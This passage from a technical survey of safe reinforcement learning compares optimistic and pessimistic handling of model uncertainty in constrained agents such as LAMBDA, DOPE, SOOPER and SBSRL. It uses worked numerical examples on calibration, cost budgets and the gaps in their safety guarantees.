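Gao and colleagues instead add cost near places where the agent has already caused harm. Their method, MICE, stores states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. It compresses each state s into a shorter vector and finds the ten nearest stored vectors, at distances l₁ to l₁₀. The extra cost is

c_memory = √( Σᵢ 0.001/(lᵢ² + 0.001) )

Before MICE rescales it, c_memory is 3.2 if all ten distances are zero, 0.95 if they are 0.1, and 0.1 if they are 1. MICE adds it to the critic's target, which becomes c + βc_memory + γQ(s′, a′), so cost estimates also rise for states that lead to the danger. MICE lowers the weight β when the critic's values exceed the costs measured in recent episodes and raises it when they are lower.

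In the experiments, MICE brought the critic's bias close to zero and had fewer violations than the methods it built on, with comparable reward. Replacing the memory with a constant extra cost of 3, 5 or 15 reduced reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3, so adding more cost everywhere does not replace adding it in the right states.

The memory can't identify a hazard the agent has never met, whereas disagreement between models sometimes can. The update also multiplies β by γⁿ at the nth step, which drives the extra cost towards zero even if the critic still underestimates costs. The proof that MICE's values converge to the true ones depends on this decay.

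### Counting the same uncertainty twice

An agent can add caution in several places, but the margins may cover the same error. Suppose a policy has a predicted total cost of 18 and the budget is 25. The ensemble's networks disagree about how far the robot slides, which gives the total a standard deviation of 4. An uncertainty penalty of one standard deviation raises the estimate to 22. Alternatively, the agent could train five critics, each on rollouts from a different network, and use the highest value, which would be about 22.7 on average. Both estimates are below the budget, so the policy passes with either method.

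If the agent does both, the critics learn from costs that already include the penalty. The critics' estimates average 22, and the highest is about 26.7, so the agent rejects the policy. It loses reward because it has added two margins for the same unknown, the sliding distance.

Separate errors need separate allowances, but adding the allowances can make the margin too large. If the sliding distance contributes a standard deviation of 4 and an independent error in the cost model contributes 3, their combined standard deviation is √(4² + 3²) = 5, whereas adding one standard deviation for each gives a margin of 7. SOOPER's theory has to add its two terms because it covers the case where both errors are as bad as possible at once, but an agent that tunes its margin by experiment doesn't have to add them.

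None of these studies compares all three placements in the same agent, so there is little evidence about which works best. Wendl and colleagues varied only SOOPER's penalty scale on a pole swing-up task. Larger scales kept the cost within the limit more consistently, while smaller ones earned somewhat more reward. That experiment changed the amount of caution but kept its placement fixed. The comparison of 20 critics with one conservative critic tested two kinds of caution in the same placement. A direct test would also need to give each version the same average margin, since otherwise one placement could look safer only because it added more cost.

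## Optimism about reward combined with pessimism about cost

Pessimism about cost rules out policies but doesn't help an agent choose among those that remain. If the agent ranks them by average predicted reward, it may settle on a familiar policy and never find out that another safe one is better. LAMBDA therefore combines a pessimistic estimate of each policy's cost with an optimistic estimate of its reward, so that uncertainty about reward counts in a policy's favour.

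### The optimisation problem

Let P be the set of plausible models. As and colleagues have LAMBDA choose the policy π that solves

maximise max_{p ∈ P} R(π, p) subject to max_{q ∈ P} C(π, q) ≤ d

Suppose a robot with a budget of 25 can take three routes, and its models make these predictions:

| Route | Reward (lowest, average, highest) | Cost (lowest, average, highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar path | 10, 10, 10 | 20, 20, 20 |
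| Gap between crates | 5, 9, 16 | 12, 16, 22 |
| Shortcut past hazards | 14, 17, 20 | 8, 22, 40 |

An agent that averages both reward and cost takes the shortcut, where the cost could be 40. If it uses the highest cost estimate but still averages reward, it always takes the familiar path, so its estimate for the gap never improves. If it uses the highest estimates of both, it tries the gap, which stays within budget under every model. If the real reward there is only 7, the agent returns to the familiar path after losing 3 points of reward.

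The models p and q may contradict each other. One may predict that the robot slips cleanly through the gap, and the other that it scrapes along a crate. This is acceptable because the agent only needs upper bounds on the real reward and the real cost, and each bound holds separately. If the agent used a single model for both, one of the bounds could fail. The model with the highest reward may predict too little cost, and the model with the highest cost may predict that the robot gets stuck and earns nothing, which would remove the reason to explore.

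The argument for pessimism is short:

1. The true model belongs to P.
2. The chosen policy meets the budget under every model in P.
3. It therefore meets the budget in reality.

The argument for optimism needs more premises:

1. The true model belongs to P, so no policy's optimistic reward is below its real reward.
2. The agent runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that pass the cost test. That figure is at least the real reward of the best policy that passes.
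3. If the chosen policy earns about as much as predicted, it is nearly as good as any policy that passes.
4. If it earns much less, the optimistic model was wrong about states that the policy visited, and the new data reduce the uncertainty there.
5. The uncertainty is limited, so such disappointments must become rare.

Premise 1 matters more for cost than for reward, because its failure for cost causes harm, while its failure for reward only leaves a good policy untried. Premises 4 and 5 depend on how the model learns, and a neural network may not become more certain everywhere it receives data. The argument covers only policies that pass the cost test, so optimism about reward may not help admit safe policies that the test wrongly rejects.

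### From upper-confidence methods to constrained problems

The optimistic half comes from upper-confidence methods, which judge each option by the top of its plausible range. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, made the idea practical for robots with continuous movements. Their agent, H-UCRL, considers every model of the form

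f(s, a) = μ(s, a) + β σ(s, a) η(s, a)

where μ is the mean prediction, σ its epistemic standard deviation, and each component of η lies between −1 and 1. Searching over all policies and models together is generally intractable, so H-UCRL treats η as an extra action. An ordinary planner can then choose both the motor commands and, in imagination only, the direction of the model's error. If the predicted stopping distance is 1.3 metres, σ is 0.24 and β is 2, the planner may assume any distance from 0.82 to 1.78 metres, whichever leads to more reward.

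Curi and colleagues tested H-UCRL on swinging up a pendulum with sparse rewards and a penalty on each action. As the penalty rose, H-UCRL still swung the pendulum up, but agents that averaged over the model's uncertainty left it hanging because the average predicted reward didn't outweigh the penalty.

H-UCRL can assume a different favourable model error at every step. The version in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) draws several plausible next states at each step and keeps the one with the highest reward. The resulting path may combine favourable errors that no single network would make.

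H-UCRL has no cost limit. When there is one, the agent could be optimistic about cost as well as reward. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, did this for CMDPs with finitely many states. Their algorithm OptCMDP subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted cost, so the best feasible policy's estimated cost is always within the limit. Some unsafe policies also have estimates within the limit, but running them reveals their true cost. Over K episodes, the total cost above the limit grows roughly as √K at most, so running four times as many episodes doubles the bound on the total and halves the bound on the average per episode.

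This total counts only policies that exceed the budget. With a budget of 25, a policy with an expected cost of 40 adds 15, and a later one with an expected cost of 10 subtracts nothing. Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed sum, in which these two policies cancel, for their Lagrangian algorithms, which need less computation. Under either measure, optimism about cost suits problems where violations are tolerable while the agent learns.

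*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. It raises both the predicted reward and the predicted cost of actions that the agent has rarely tried. It also lets the planner assume the most favourable transition probabilities within their error bounds, and uses the same probabilities to check the cost budget. This might seem to cancel the pessimism, since the planner can assume transitions that avoid harm.

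The added cost is large enough to prevent this. Let b(s, a) be the error bound on the transition probabilities, summed over next states. The true and favourable probabilities both lie within b of the observed frequencies, so they differ by at most 2b. In an episode of H steps with costs between 0 and 1, future cost lies between 0 and H, so this difference can change expected future cost by at most bH. DOPE adds bH to the cost of each step, plus a term for errors in the cost function. By the same reasoning as in the cost simulation lemma, a policy that satisfies the cost constraint with these additions under the favourable model is therefore feasible under the true one.

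With high probability, every policy that DOPE runs is feasible, and the total reward it loses compared with the best feasible policy grows roughly as √K. DOPE requires a safe starting policy with a known expected cost d_b below the budget d. It first runs this policy for a number of episodes proportional to 1/(d − d_b)², so halving the gap between d_b and d quadruples the number of episodes.

Bura and colleagues simulated a three-state problem and a media-streaming device. OptCMDP exceeded the cost limit in both, while DOPE never did. OptPess-LP was also safe, but it kept to its starting policy for much longer. This earlier algorithm uses a reward bonus and a cost penalty but does not assume favourable transitions. A reward bonus alone may therefore be too weak to offset a pessimistic cost constraint.

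### How LAMBDA estimates the two bounds

LAMBDA can't count visits to camera images or search all plausible neural networks, so it estimates both maxima by sampling. After each real episode, it repeats the following steps 100 times:

1. It picks 32 recorded sequences of 50 steps, updates the world model on them, and infers a latent state for each step.
2. It draws five posterior samples using SWAG.
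3. From each latent state, it runs the current policy for 15 steps in each of the five models.
4. It adds up the estimated reward values along each rollout. These values combine predicted rewards with the critic's estimate of what follows. It does the same for cost.
5. For each starting state, it keeps the largest of the five reward totals and, separately, the largest of the five cost totals.
6. It uses these values to train both critics and the policy, and then updates the Lagrange multiplier λ.

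This amounts to 32 × 50 × 5 × 15 × 100, or 12 million imagined steps for every real episode of 1,000 steps.

Write R̂ and Ĉ for the resulting estimates of reward and cost. The policy maximises R̂ − Ψ, where Ψ is the augmented Lagrangian's penalty:

Ψ = λ(Ĉ − d) + (μ/2)(Ĉ − d)²  if λ + μ(Ĉ − d) ≥ 0
Ψ = −λ²/(2μ)  otherwise

The weight on cost is the slope of Ψ, which is λ + μ(Ĉ − d) in the first case and zero in the second. With λ = 0.5, μ = 0.01 and a budget of 25, an estimated cost of 35 immediately raises the weight to 0.6. A plain Lagrangian would keep it at 0.5 until the next update of λ. The squared term acts like the proportional term in Stooke and colleagues' controller. With the same μ and budget, if λ is 0.1 and the estimated cost is 10, the weight is zero and the policy is trained on reward alone.

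Pessimism has little effect while the weight on cost is small. LAMBDA's published settings start λ at 10⁻⁶ and μ at 5 × 10⁻⁹, so cost has almost no influence on the policy at first, however high Ĉ is. LAMBDA met the budget on all six Safety Gym tasks by the end of training, but As and colleagues describe meeting it during training as an open question.

The algorithm is also more pessimistic than the optimisation problem requires. The constraint uses the highest of the models' average costs over all starting states, whereas LAMBDA takes the highest cost for each starting state and then averages. Suppose model A predicts a cost of 4 from half of the starting states and 0 from the rest, while model B predicts the reverse. Each model's average is 2, but LAMBDA's estimate is 4.

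To test the two bounds, As and colleagues replaced them with averages over rollouts from five sampled models. LAMBDA generally found safer policies with higher reward than this version, which failed to learn PointButton1, the button-pressing task. This supports combining optimism and pessimism but doesn't show how much each contributes, because the test removed both together. The failure to press the buttons looks like a lack of exploration, which would suggest that removing optimism caused it, but checking this would require a version that uses the highest cost and the average reward.

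### How often the true cost exceeds the largest of five

LAMBDA bounds a policy's cost by the largest of its costs under five models sampled from the posterior. If the posterior is correct, the true cost behaves like a sixth draw from the same distribution, and each of the six is equally likely to be the largest. The true cost therefore exceeds the bound with probability 1/6, or about 17%, whatever the shape of the distribution. With N models, the probability is 1/(N + 1). Reducing it to 5% takes 19 models and about 46 million imagined steps per episode, and reducing it to 1% takes 99 models.

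Underestimating cost leads to a violation only if the policy's cost is close enough to the budget. But a constrained agent's policy often ends up close to the budget, because reward tends to rise as the agent uses more of it.

The posterior is also unlikely to be correct, since the predictions of SWAG's models may be too similar. If the true cost and the sampled estimates are normally distributed with the same mean, but the true cost has twice the standard deviation, the true cost exceeds the largest of five estimates 29% of the time. If all the models share an error, this probability can be far higher.

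The calculation also assumes that the policy was chosen independently of the five draws. An agent that always trained against the same five models could find a policy that exploits them all. LAMBDA makes this harder by drawing new models for every update. Over many updates, the cost used to train the policy averages out to the expected maximum of five draws, which is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for a normal distribution. The rule then acts much like an uncertainty penalty on total cost with a scale of 1.16.

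That standard deviation reflects chance as well as epistemic uncertainty, because LAMBDA generates only one random rollout per model from each starting state. Suppose all five models are identical and correct, with a mean cost of 2 per rollout and a standard deviation of 1.5 from randomness alone. The largest of five totals then averages 2 + 1.16 × 1.5 ≈ 3.7, even though there is no epistemic uncertainty. The same happens with reward, so LAMBDA favours policies whose rewards vary a lot by chance.

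This noise makes underestimates of expected cost rarer. If randomness and epistemic uncertainty have equal standard deviations, the chance that the true expected cost exceeds the largest of five estimates falls from 17% to about 11%. But the extra margin is misplaced, because it is largest where the environment is most random. Averaging ten rollouts per model before taking the maximum would cut the excess in the example from 1.7 to 0.55, but would take ten times the computation.

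### Seeking the unknown and avoiding chance

Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty and treat them differently. Their planner, RAZER, scores an action sequence by

predicted reward + w_E · (total disagreement) − w_A · (total noise) − w_S · (number of steps with a violation probability above δ)

where the weights w set the importance of each term. RAZER is optimistic about epistemic uncertainty and pessimistic about aleatoric uncertainty. It estimates both from a probabilistic ensemble, like PETS.

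In one test, an agent had to cross lava by one of three bridges. The longest had walls, another had none, and the shortest was exposed to random gusts of wind. The agent explored much more of the maze with the bonus for disagreement than without it, when the planner found one route and explored little else. The bonus must exclude noise, because otherwise the agent would keep returning to the windy bridge after it had nothing more to learn there. Once the model had enough data, a planner that ignored noise reached the goal 58% of the time. RAZER's penalty raised this to as much as 96%, though too large a penalty made the agent slow.

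This approach makes sense when mistakes during training do little harm but a single bad outcome after training would be serious. A robot can safely fall into the lava many times in a simulator, but its final policy should avoid the windy bridge even if crossing it gives a good average reward. If the robot learns in the real world, the bonus draws it to places where its predictions of harm are least reliable. In a CMDP with a limit on expected cost, the penalty on noise also reduces reward, and it isn't needed to satisfy the limit.

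RAZER's safety term is more like LAMBDA's constraint than its other two terms suggest. It calculates the probability of a violation from both kinds of uncertainty, so disagreement counts in favour of a sequence's reward but against its safety. When Vlastelica and colleagues added this term, a four-legged robot leaning over a fragile object rarely committed violations, with a slight loss of accuracy. However, the planner used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of a learned model, so the result is little evidence of how the term handles errors from lack of data. In a second test, the agent did learn its model, and a simulated runner under a low ceiling also had far fewer violations.

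### Optimistic exploration without a world model

Two recent model-free agents derive their bounds from disagreement among critics. Unlike LAMBDA, they are optimistic about cost as well as reward when choosing which direction to explore.

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) give a reason for this choice in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their maze, a short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and a long path always costs 4. The agent must keep the average cost of its worst 5% of outcomes below 5. When a guard is present 10% of the time, only the long path meets this limit. In that setting, a cautious agent called WCSAC learned to take the long path in three of ten training runs. It could get stuck and take neither path, probably because it overestimated the cost of the long one. ORAC, which adds optimistic exploration to WCSAC,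 learned to take the long path in eight of ten runs.

ORAC is still cautious about randomness because it considers the worst outcomes, but it lowers its estimate of their cost where the critics disagree. In a standard navigation task, it earned only slightly more reward than WCSAC (34.2 against 33.8) at almost the same cost. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC doesn't guarantee safety while it explores.

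COX-Q, from Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, adds a limit on how far exploration can go. It starts from the action that its current policy prefers and shifts it as follows:

1. If the predicted cost is within budget, it moves the action towards higher optimistic reward.
2. If the predicted cost is over budget, it looks for a direction that also lowers the optimistic cost, and removes any part of the movement that would raise cost or reduce reward.
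3. It shortens the movement so that the critics' average predicted cost stays within budget. If the prediction is 22, the budget is 25 and a full movement would add 6, the agent goes half as far.
4. It reduces the maximum movement when recent real costs are over budget.

On simulated driving tasks, Li and colleagues compared COX-Q against ORAC's exploration rule and against CAL, which uses conservative cost estimates but no optimistic exploration. The table shows collisions and off-road events over about 500,000 training steps, and collisions in 2,000 test drives.

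| Scenario | Training: CAL | Training: ORAC rule | Training: COX-Q | Test: CAL | Test: ORAC rule | Test: COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Intersection | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 | 36 | 28 | 21 |

COX-Q avoided most of the extra harm that ORAC's rule caused in training, and its final policies crashed less often than CAL's. However, its exploration led to more unsafe events in training than CAL had in every scenario. Each method had only one training run per scenario, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

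These agents show that optimism about reward doesn't require a world model, but limiting cost is harder without one. COX-Q applies its cost limit to the critics' average prediction, with no margin for epistemic uncertainty. If that prediction is as likely to be too low as too high, an action whose predicted cost just meets the limit has an even chance of exceeding it. In navigation tasks, where costs are rare, the critics underestimated cost early in training and COX-Q exceeded its budget, with or without optimistic exploration. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated cost was the main obstacle in these tasks, and suggest combining their method with a world model.

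A world model could help by letting the agent simulate rare collisions and look several steps ahead, whereas ORAC and COX-Q only adjust one action at a time. But LAMBDA also relies on a cost critic for everything beyond its 15-step rollouts, so it could underestimate cost in the same way. Neither of the model-free studies included an agent with a world model, so they don't show whether one would solve the problem.

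## When pessimism guarantees safety during learning

LAMBDA's argument for pessimism requires the true model to be one of the plausible ones, but five posterior samples of a neural network will almost never include it. For other methods, the goal is to prove that every policy the agent runs while it learns is feasible, given the more precise premise that the agent's error bounds contain the true dynamics.

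### What calibration means

Suppose the next state is f(s, a) plus random noise, where f is the unknown true dynamics. After episode n, the model predicts a mean μₙ(s, a) with an epistemic standard deviation σₙ(s, a). The model is calibrated if there are numbers βₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(s, a) − μₙ(s, a)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(s, a)  for all states s, actions a and episodes n

The inequality must hold for each component of the state. In the earlier H-UCRL example, this means the true average stopping distance must lie between 0.82 and 1.78 metres. Curi and colleagues make this assumption for H-UCRL and point out that it concerns only one-step predictions, which are easier to get right than predictions of whole rollouts.

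This is much stricter than the usual meaning of calibration, under which 95% intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time. Here a single miss, in any state and any episode, means the bounds have failed. If they held with 95% probability in each of 100 episodes, independently, they would hold in all 100 with only 0.6% probability.

Wendl and colleagues count a function as a plausible model only if it lies within the bounds of every episode so far. The set of plausible models can therefore only shrink, so a policy that meets the budget under all of them will still do so in later episodes.

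### From calibration to safety

Calibration makes LAMBDA's argument for pessimism more precise, and step 4 adds a premise:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics are in the plausible set in every episode.
2. The highest cost of a policy over the plausible set is then at least its true cost, because the true dynamics are one of the candidates.
3. The agent runs a policy only if this highest cost is at most d.
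4. At least one such policy exists.
5. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs is feasible.

Only the event in step 1 can fail, and it concerns the dynamics rather than any particular policy, so the guarantee holds however many policies the agent compares. The same is true of CAP's theorem for finite state spaces, which uses visit counts in place of σ. For continuous states, As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) proved in *ACTSAFE* that their agent is safe in every episode.

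Step 2 is pure logic. Step 3 is a rule the agent follows, although finding the highest cost exactly is usually intractable. Steps 1 and 4 depend on premises about the environment that can be disputed.

### A known limit on the complexity of the dynamics

For a Gaussian process, step 1 can be proved if the difference between the true dynamics and the model's initial guess belongs to a known class of functions, and the designer knows a bound B on its norm in each component. The class is the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains all weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different points, and the limits of such sums. A function's norm grows as the function becomes larger or more wiggly. For example, if the kernel has a height of 1, a copy scaled to a height of 3 has a norm of 3.

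With q state variables, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give

βₙ = B + √( 2(Γₙ + 1 + ln(q/δ)) )

where Γₙ is the most information that the data collected by episode n could provide about one component. With B = 1, q = 4 and δ = 0.05, β is 4.3 before any data arrive and 6.5 when Γₙ reaches 10. The bounds can still narrow, because σₙ shrinks where the agent has data.

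B, the assumed limit on the function's norm, is unknown. Data can show that a chosen value is too small, but not that it is large enough, because the function could have a narrow spike between the observed points that raises its norm without affecting any observation. If the chosen value is too small, the bounds may fail precisely where the agent has never been. Collisions are also a problem because they can make the function jump, and with a continuous kernel, no function with a jump belongs to the class, however large B is.

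Vignola and colleagues reply that no policy can be shown to be safe without some assumption about the dynamics. They interpret B as the mismatch between a simulator and reality, which engineers may be able to estimate. They are right that a guarantee needs some assumption of this kind, but engineers must still justify the particular kernel and bound for each robot. A larger B is more cautious, but it widens the bounds and rules out more policies.

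### Gaussian noise

The proofs also assume that the noise is Gaussian, with the same known standard deviation ω everywhere. This assumption makes it possible to convert an error in the predicted state into an error in cost. If two models predict next states a distance e apart, their expected future costs differ by at most e/ω times the largest possible future cost. The difference is small when e is small compared with ω, because the two next-state distributions then overlap almost completely.

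Halving the noise level ω therefore doubles the penalty scale, although a more predictable environment ought to be easier to learn. Total variation has a similar weakness as a measure of model error. Vignola and colleagues note that smooth costs, dynamics and policies could replace Gaussian noise, but the amount of data needed would then grow exponentially with episode length.

SOOPER's proof assumes Gaussian noise added to the next state, but real disturbances are rarely Gaussian. To test how much this matters, Wendl and colleagues added uniform noise of up to ±0.25 to the agent's actions, which range from −1 to 1. This noise also passes through the dynamics instead of being added directly to the next state. The agent still met its budget in every task, which suggests that the method tolerates such noise, although the proof doesn't cover it.

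### A policy that is safe from the start

Step 4 requires a policy that meets the budget under every model that is plausible before learning begins, and Vignola and colleagues require it to do so with some margin. This initial policy only has to be safe, and it can earn very little reward. A wheeled robot, for example, could start from a policy that barely moves. Wendl and colleagues trained their initial policies in simulators with SPiDR's penalty, or on recorded data with a penalty like MOPO's.

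*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) also concludes that safe exploration is almost impossible in a completely unknown environment. The objection is therefore strongest where prior knowledge is poor. When more models are plausible at the start, fewer policies are safe under all of them, and there may be none. A drone in flight, for example, has no safe default action comparable to standing still.

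### A limit on expected cost

The guarantee is that, with probability 1 − δ, the error bounds hold and every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the budget. The cost of a single episode still varies around that expectation, and Vignola and colleagues state explicitly that they don't limit this variation. A feasible policy can therefore have a few very bad episodes without violating the guarantee.

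A stricter approach is to require safety at every step. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, the model assigns each state and action a set of possible next states, and it is calibrated if this set always contains the true one. An action is safe if every state in the set is safe. This rules out the very bad episode, but it doesn't work with Gaussian noise, which can move the robot any distance with some tiny probability, so the set would have to include every state. Guaranteeing safety at every step therefore requires assuming a firm limit on the disturbances. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both leave guarantees for individual states to future work.

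### SOOPER's handover rule

SOOPER checks its safety during the episode. It has an exploring policy, which it is still training, and a conservative prior policy, which is the initial safe policy. Whenever the exploring policy proposes an action a in state s, the agent calculates

Φ = (discounted cost so far) + γᵗ Q(s, a)

where Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a and then following the prior policy for the rest of the episode. To obtain Q, the agent uses the mean model and adds κ‖σₙ‖ to the cost of each step, where ‖σₙ‖ is the overall size of the standard deviations. If Φ is below the budget d, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over.

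With a budget of 25, and ignoring discounting, an episode might go as follows:

| Cost so far | Predicted cost from here | Uncertainty penalty | Φ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3 | 15 | Explore |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 22 | Explore |
| 11 | 9 | 6 | 26 | Hand over |

Without the penalty, the last sum would have been 20 and the agent would have continued. The agent only needs to be able to finish the episode within the cost limit by following the prior policy, so the exploring policy doesn't have to be safe on its own and can visit states that the prior policy would avoid.

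Wendl and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that, if the premises hold, this rule keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The penalty scale κ is the one given earlier for errors in the next state, but C must also be at least the upper bound on the kernel. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, β = 2 and noise of 0.1, κ was 5,940 per unit of model uncertainty.

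Suppose the noise in each state variable is 0.1, the prior policy has a predicted discounted cost of 20, and the budget is 25. The penalties can then total at most 5, so the discounted uncertainties along the rollout can total at most 5/5,940, or about 0.00084. The discount weights add up to 100, so the average uncertainty per step can be at most about 0.0000084. Reducing a Gaussian process's uncertainty to that level would take roughly 560 million observations at or near every point of the rollout.

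The exact constants matter less than the order of magnitude. Vignola and colleagues do the same proof step without the factor that depends on the number of state variables, and dropping that factor would reduce κ to 1,980. But β = 2 is optimistic. With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, their formula gives a β of at least 4.3 for four state variables, and SOOPER's κ would then be about 12,700. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treated κ as an adjustable setting, much as Ma and colleagues did for CAP.

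Part of the protection doesn't depend on κ or on calibration. An action passes the test only if its cost plus the cost so far is below d. So if the agent knows the cost function, the exploring policy can never exceed the discounted budget on its own, and any overrun must come after the handover.

However, the proof of Theorem 1 has a gap. It treats the handover as permanent, although the rule as printed repeats the test at every step. Even a permanent handover isn't enough, because the test limits the average cost over the possible next states, while the agent decides whether to hand over after seeing which state occurred.

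For example, suppose the model is perfect and the budget is 25. An exploratory move incurs no immediate cost and leads, with equal probability, to a state where the prior policy's future cost is 40 or to one where it is 0. The average is 20, so the move is allowed. In the first state, the agent switches to the prior policy and incurs 40. In the second, it still has its whole budget and may explore further at a cost of 24. Its expected cost is therefore (40 + 24)/2 = 32, which exceeds the budget.

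The expected overrun is limited by how far a random outcome in a single step can raise the prior policy's future cost. If this increase is at most m, the agent can eliminate the expected overrun by handing over to the prior policy when Φ reaches d − m, provided that the prior policy meets the budget from every starting state. For a robot that acts 60 times a second, m is probably small most of the time but could be large at the edge of a drop.

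### SBSRL's joint constraint

SBSRL avoids this problem by checking the expected cost of a whole policy before the episode starts. Instead of searching for the worst plausible model, it draws M functions f₁ to f_M from the Gaussian process before it has any data. It then requires the policy to satisfy

C(π, fᵢ) ≤ d − Δ  for every i from 1 to M

With enough samples, at least one is likely to be within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics in every component and at every state and action. The agent can't tell which one, so it requires the policy to pass under all of them. The reduction in the budget, Δ, covers the remaining difference between the close sample and reality. For an episode of T steps, each with a cost of at most C_max, it is

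Δ = ζ √q T² C_max / ω

As data arrive, SBSRL clips each sample to the model's current error bounds. If a sample predicts a stopping distance of 1.9 metres and the bounds are 0.82 and 1.78, SBSRL lowers the prediction to 1.78. When the model is calibrated, clipping can only move a sample closer to the truth, so a sample that starts close stays close. The agent becomes less cautious as it collects data, but its safety still comes from the samples it drew at the start.

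Vignola and colleagues prove that every policy that passes is feasible, in all episodes, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. One δ allows for a failure of calibration and the other for the chance that no sample is close enough. The required number of samples is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−q(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

The small-ball exponent φ(ζ) is defined so that one component of a random function stays within ζ of the initial guess everywhere with probability e^(−φ(ζ)). The term B²/2 accounts for the distance between the initial guess and the true dynamics, and the factor q appears because all components must be close at once.

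With q = 4, B = 1 and φ(ζ) = 3, the exponent is 4 × 3.5 = 14. Each sample is close to the truth with probability at least e⁻¹⁴, or about 1 in 1.2 million. For δ = 0.05, the agent needs about 3.6 million samples. Each additional state variable multiplies this number by 33, while reducing δ to 0.01 multiplies it by only 1.5.

An exponent of 3 is also optimistic. With ω = 0.1, C_max = 1 and episodes of 100 steps, limiting Δ to 1 requires ζ to be 0.000005. If the Gaussian process has an initial standard deviation of 0.1, a function drawn from it has only a 0.00004 probability of being that close to the initial guess at even a single point. The exponent is then at least 10, and M exceeds 8 billion billion. The figure of 3.6 million applies only if the initial model is extremely accurate.

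Vignola and colleagues' experiments used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and 5 networks with neural ensembles. For the example with an exponent of 3, the formula guarantees only about a 1 in 40,000 chance that 30 samples include a close one. Most of the Gaussian process experiments also drew each predicted transition separately instead of following one sampled function, and the theory doesn't cover drawing them separately.

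Far fewer samples can still work because the proof requires a sample that matches the true dynamics everywhere, whereas a policy is safe if just one sample predicts at least as much cost as the policy really incurs. If the true dynamics were a random draw from the same distribution as the samples, 19 samples would be enough to cover a given policy's cost 95% of the time, as with LAMBDA. Vignola and colleagues instead treat the true dynamics as one fixed function, which the distribution may represent badly. Most of the increase from 19 samples to millions comes from covering that case for every policy at once.

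### What carries over to neural ensembles

The larger experiments use neural ensembles instead of Gaussian processes, and only part of the argument survives the change.

| Step | Gaussian process | Neural ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| The error bounds contain the true dynamics everywhere | Proved, given the kernel, B and the noise | Assumed |
| The highest plausible cost is at least the true cost | Follows | Follows if the bounds hold |
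| One of M samples is close to the truth | Proved for large M | No known result |
| Policies meet the budget during learning | Proved if the agent meets the constraints exactly | Observed in experiments |

The conditional claim in the second row is true for any model. If a neural ensemble's bounds contained the true dynamics, a policy that met the budget under every model within those bounds would be feasible. SBSRL's sample count doesn't carry over to neural ensembles, because it depends on how a Gaussian process generates random functions. So Vignola and colleagues call their neural version a heuristic that the theorems don't cover.

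Curi et al. acknowledge that neural networks are not calibrated in general, but say that recalibration can make them satisfy the definition. They cite a 2018 method by Kuleshov et al. that compares predictions with held-out data and adjusts the intervals until, for example, 90% of outcomes fall within the 90% intervals. Wendl et al. and As et al. refer to the same method.

Recalibration is useful but doesn't satisfy the definition, because it corrects the bounds only on average over states like those in the held-out data. The proof needs bounds that hold in every state, including those that a new policy will be the first to visit. Even if 99.9% of one-step predictions fell within their bounds, there would be about 100 misses in 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, and training could lead the policy to the states where they occur. Good coverage also doesn't show that σ measures epistemic uncertainty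 correctly, because the held-out outcomes contain noise and the coverage may partly result from a wide allowance for it.

The neural versions also need data before their bounds are meaningful. As and colleagues consider it impractical to ensure safety with a randomly initialised network and no other prior knowledge, so they gave their agent 200,000 steps to calibrate its world model, during which it could violate the constraint without penalty. The claim of safety during learning therefore covers only what happens after this warm-up. For a real race car, Vignola and colleagues instead recorded 25,000 transitions with a safe but mediocre policy.

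After that, the evidence for safety is empirical. On simulated benchmarks, the neural version of SBSRL stayed within its budget throughout training in all 25 runs of each task. Even if the runs were independent, 25 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11% at 95% confidence, and they were not fully independent because each group of five started from the same pretrained model.

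## Exploring to widen the set of policies known to be safe

A pessimistic agent runs only policies in its safe set, meaning those that meet the cost budget under every model still plausible. At first, the best feasible policy may lie outside this set because some plausible model predicts that it will exceed the budget. The agent needs data that rule this model out, and running policies chosen for their reward may never produce such data.

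### A trap with two corridors

Suppose a robot with a cost budget of 25 can reach its goal through corridor A, which is familiar, or corridor B, where its wheels' grip on the floor is uncertain. It can also drive a short way into B, turn round and take A. The grip affects cost but not reward.

| Policy | Reward | Plausible costs | Total model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor A | 10 | 5 | 0.1 |
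| Short look into B, then A | 8 | 6 to 12 | 2 |
| Corridor B | 20 | 8 to 40 | 6 |

The real cost of B is 12, so B is the best policy. But an agent that is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, such as LAMBDA, rejects B because its cost could be 40. Of the other two policies, A earns more, so the agent takes A. It gathers more data about A, faces the same choice in the next episode, and stays in corridor A forever. A single look into B might narrow B's plausible costs to between 10 and 15, but the look earns 8 instead of 10.

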